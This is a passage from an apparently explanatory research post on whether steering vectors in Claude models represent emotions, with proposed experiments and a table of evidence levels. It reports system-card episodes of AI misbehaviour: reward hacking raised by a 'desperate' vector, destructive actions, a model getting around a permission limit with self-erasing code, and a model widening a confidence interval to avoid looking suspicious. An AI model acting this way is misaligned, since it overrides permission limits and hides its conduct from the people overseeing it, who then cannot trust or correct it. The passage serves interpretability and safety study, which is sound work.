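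When Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model with the vectors and asked "What just happened?", it usually replied that it had no information, and it didn't invent events from the stories. This counts against a crude version of the rival explanation, in which the vectors carry the plots of the stories. They could still carry something as abstract as "few options left".

Peiris's own evidence comes mainly from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report that Anthropic published with that model:

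- **An impossible proof:** The "desperate" reading rose while the model was failing and fell when it settled on a trivial approach. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" then rose as it presented a wrong proof. Peiris considers satisfaction with a wrong answer odd for an emotion. But people also feel satisfied when they wrongly believe they have succeeded, so this depends on whether the model had recognized the error.
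- **Destructive actions:** Vectors for pleasant emotions made destructive actions more common. Vectors for unpleasant emotions made them rarer, as did vectors for traits such as perfectionism. Peiris suggests that paranoia and perfectionism both put the model into a careful, risk-aware context. This fits the rival better, because perfectionism isn't an emotion.
- **Composed cheating:** In Claude Sonnet 4.5, adding the "desperate" vector increased reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, but the text showed no sign of desperation. Steering away from "calm" also increased it, this time with visibly agitated text. The vectors can therefore change behavior without changing the tone, which either hypothesis could accommodate.

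The system card also reports that emotion readings on preferred tasks correlated more strongly with arousal (0.35 to 0.43) than with pleasantness (−0.14 to 0.22). In Claude Sonnet 4.5, pleasantness explained the preference results better. The analyses differ, so these findings don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that the role of pleasantness may not carry over to other models or tasks.

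Peiris proposes separating the hypotheses by applying both emotion vectors and SAE features to the same episodes. In one, the model got around a permission limit with code that erased itself. In another, it widened a confidence interval to avoid looking suspicious. The system card reports active SAE features for concealment and strategic manipulation in these episodes, but no emotion readings. If the emotion readings were flat while the SAE features were active, the emotion vectors would miss what matters most for safety. Peiris also suggests checking whether SAE features for reward hacking become active before the "desperate" reading rises, and notes that Anthropic may already have some of these results.

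The measurement would help anyone who monitors models with emotion vectors, but it wouldn't fully settle the dispute. A reading could stay flat during concealment because the model's emotion representations are real but play no part in concealment. And if an SAE feature became active before the "desperate" reading rose, that order alone wouldn't show that either one caused the cheating.

A more direct test would vary desperation and lack of options separately. Some prompts would describe a calm agent with one option left, and others a desperate agent with many options. A researcher could use these prompts to compute a direction for desperation and another for a lack of options, then remove from each the part it shares with the other. The researcher could then steer the model with each direction in tasks that allow cheating and see which one makes cheating more common. If both do, the model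 probably uses both kinds of information.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Gupta and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence for claims about behaviors such as deception. Behavioral evidence shows what a model does in a particular setting. Functional evidence shows that the behavior has a consistent effect, such as misleading people. Causal-mechanistic evidence shows why the behavior happens and requires interventions and tests of other explanations. A study doesn't have to work through the levels in order, because it can establish a narrow mechanism without showing that it causes harm.

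The levels need some adapting for claims about directions. Gupta and colleagues count a condition in the prompt as a possible cause, so a controlled prompt test can provide causal evidence that fear in the prompt raises a reading. For the claim that the reading changes the reply, the same test provides only a correlation. This is how the levels might apply to an "afraid" direction:

| Claim | Closest level | Evidence needed |
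|---|---|---|
| The reading is higher on frightening texts. | behavioral | readings on labeled texts from new sources, compared with a surface-only baseline |
| Fear in the prompt raises the reading. | causal, for the first link | matched or crossed prompts that change fear and keep its rivals fixed |
| A higher reading can change the reply. | causal, for the second link | steering at moderate strengths, compared with control directions |
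| The model needs the direction to give an urgent reply. | causal, for the second link | ablation that removes the urgency and leaves other abilities intact |
| Fear in the prompt makes the reply urgent through this direction. | causal, for both links | swapped readings between matched prompts, with a swap of the whole component as a check |
| The model uses the direction as a representation of fear, and not of danger or a lack of options. | causal, for both links | prompts and interventions for which fear and its rivals predict different results |
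| The effect on replies matters to users. | functional | measured effects on people across realistic conversations |
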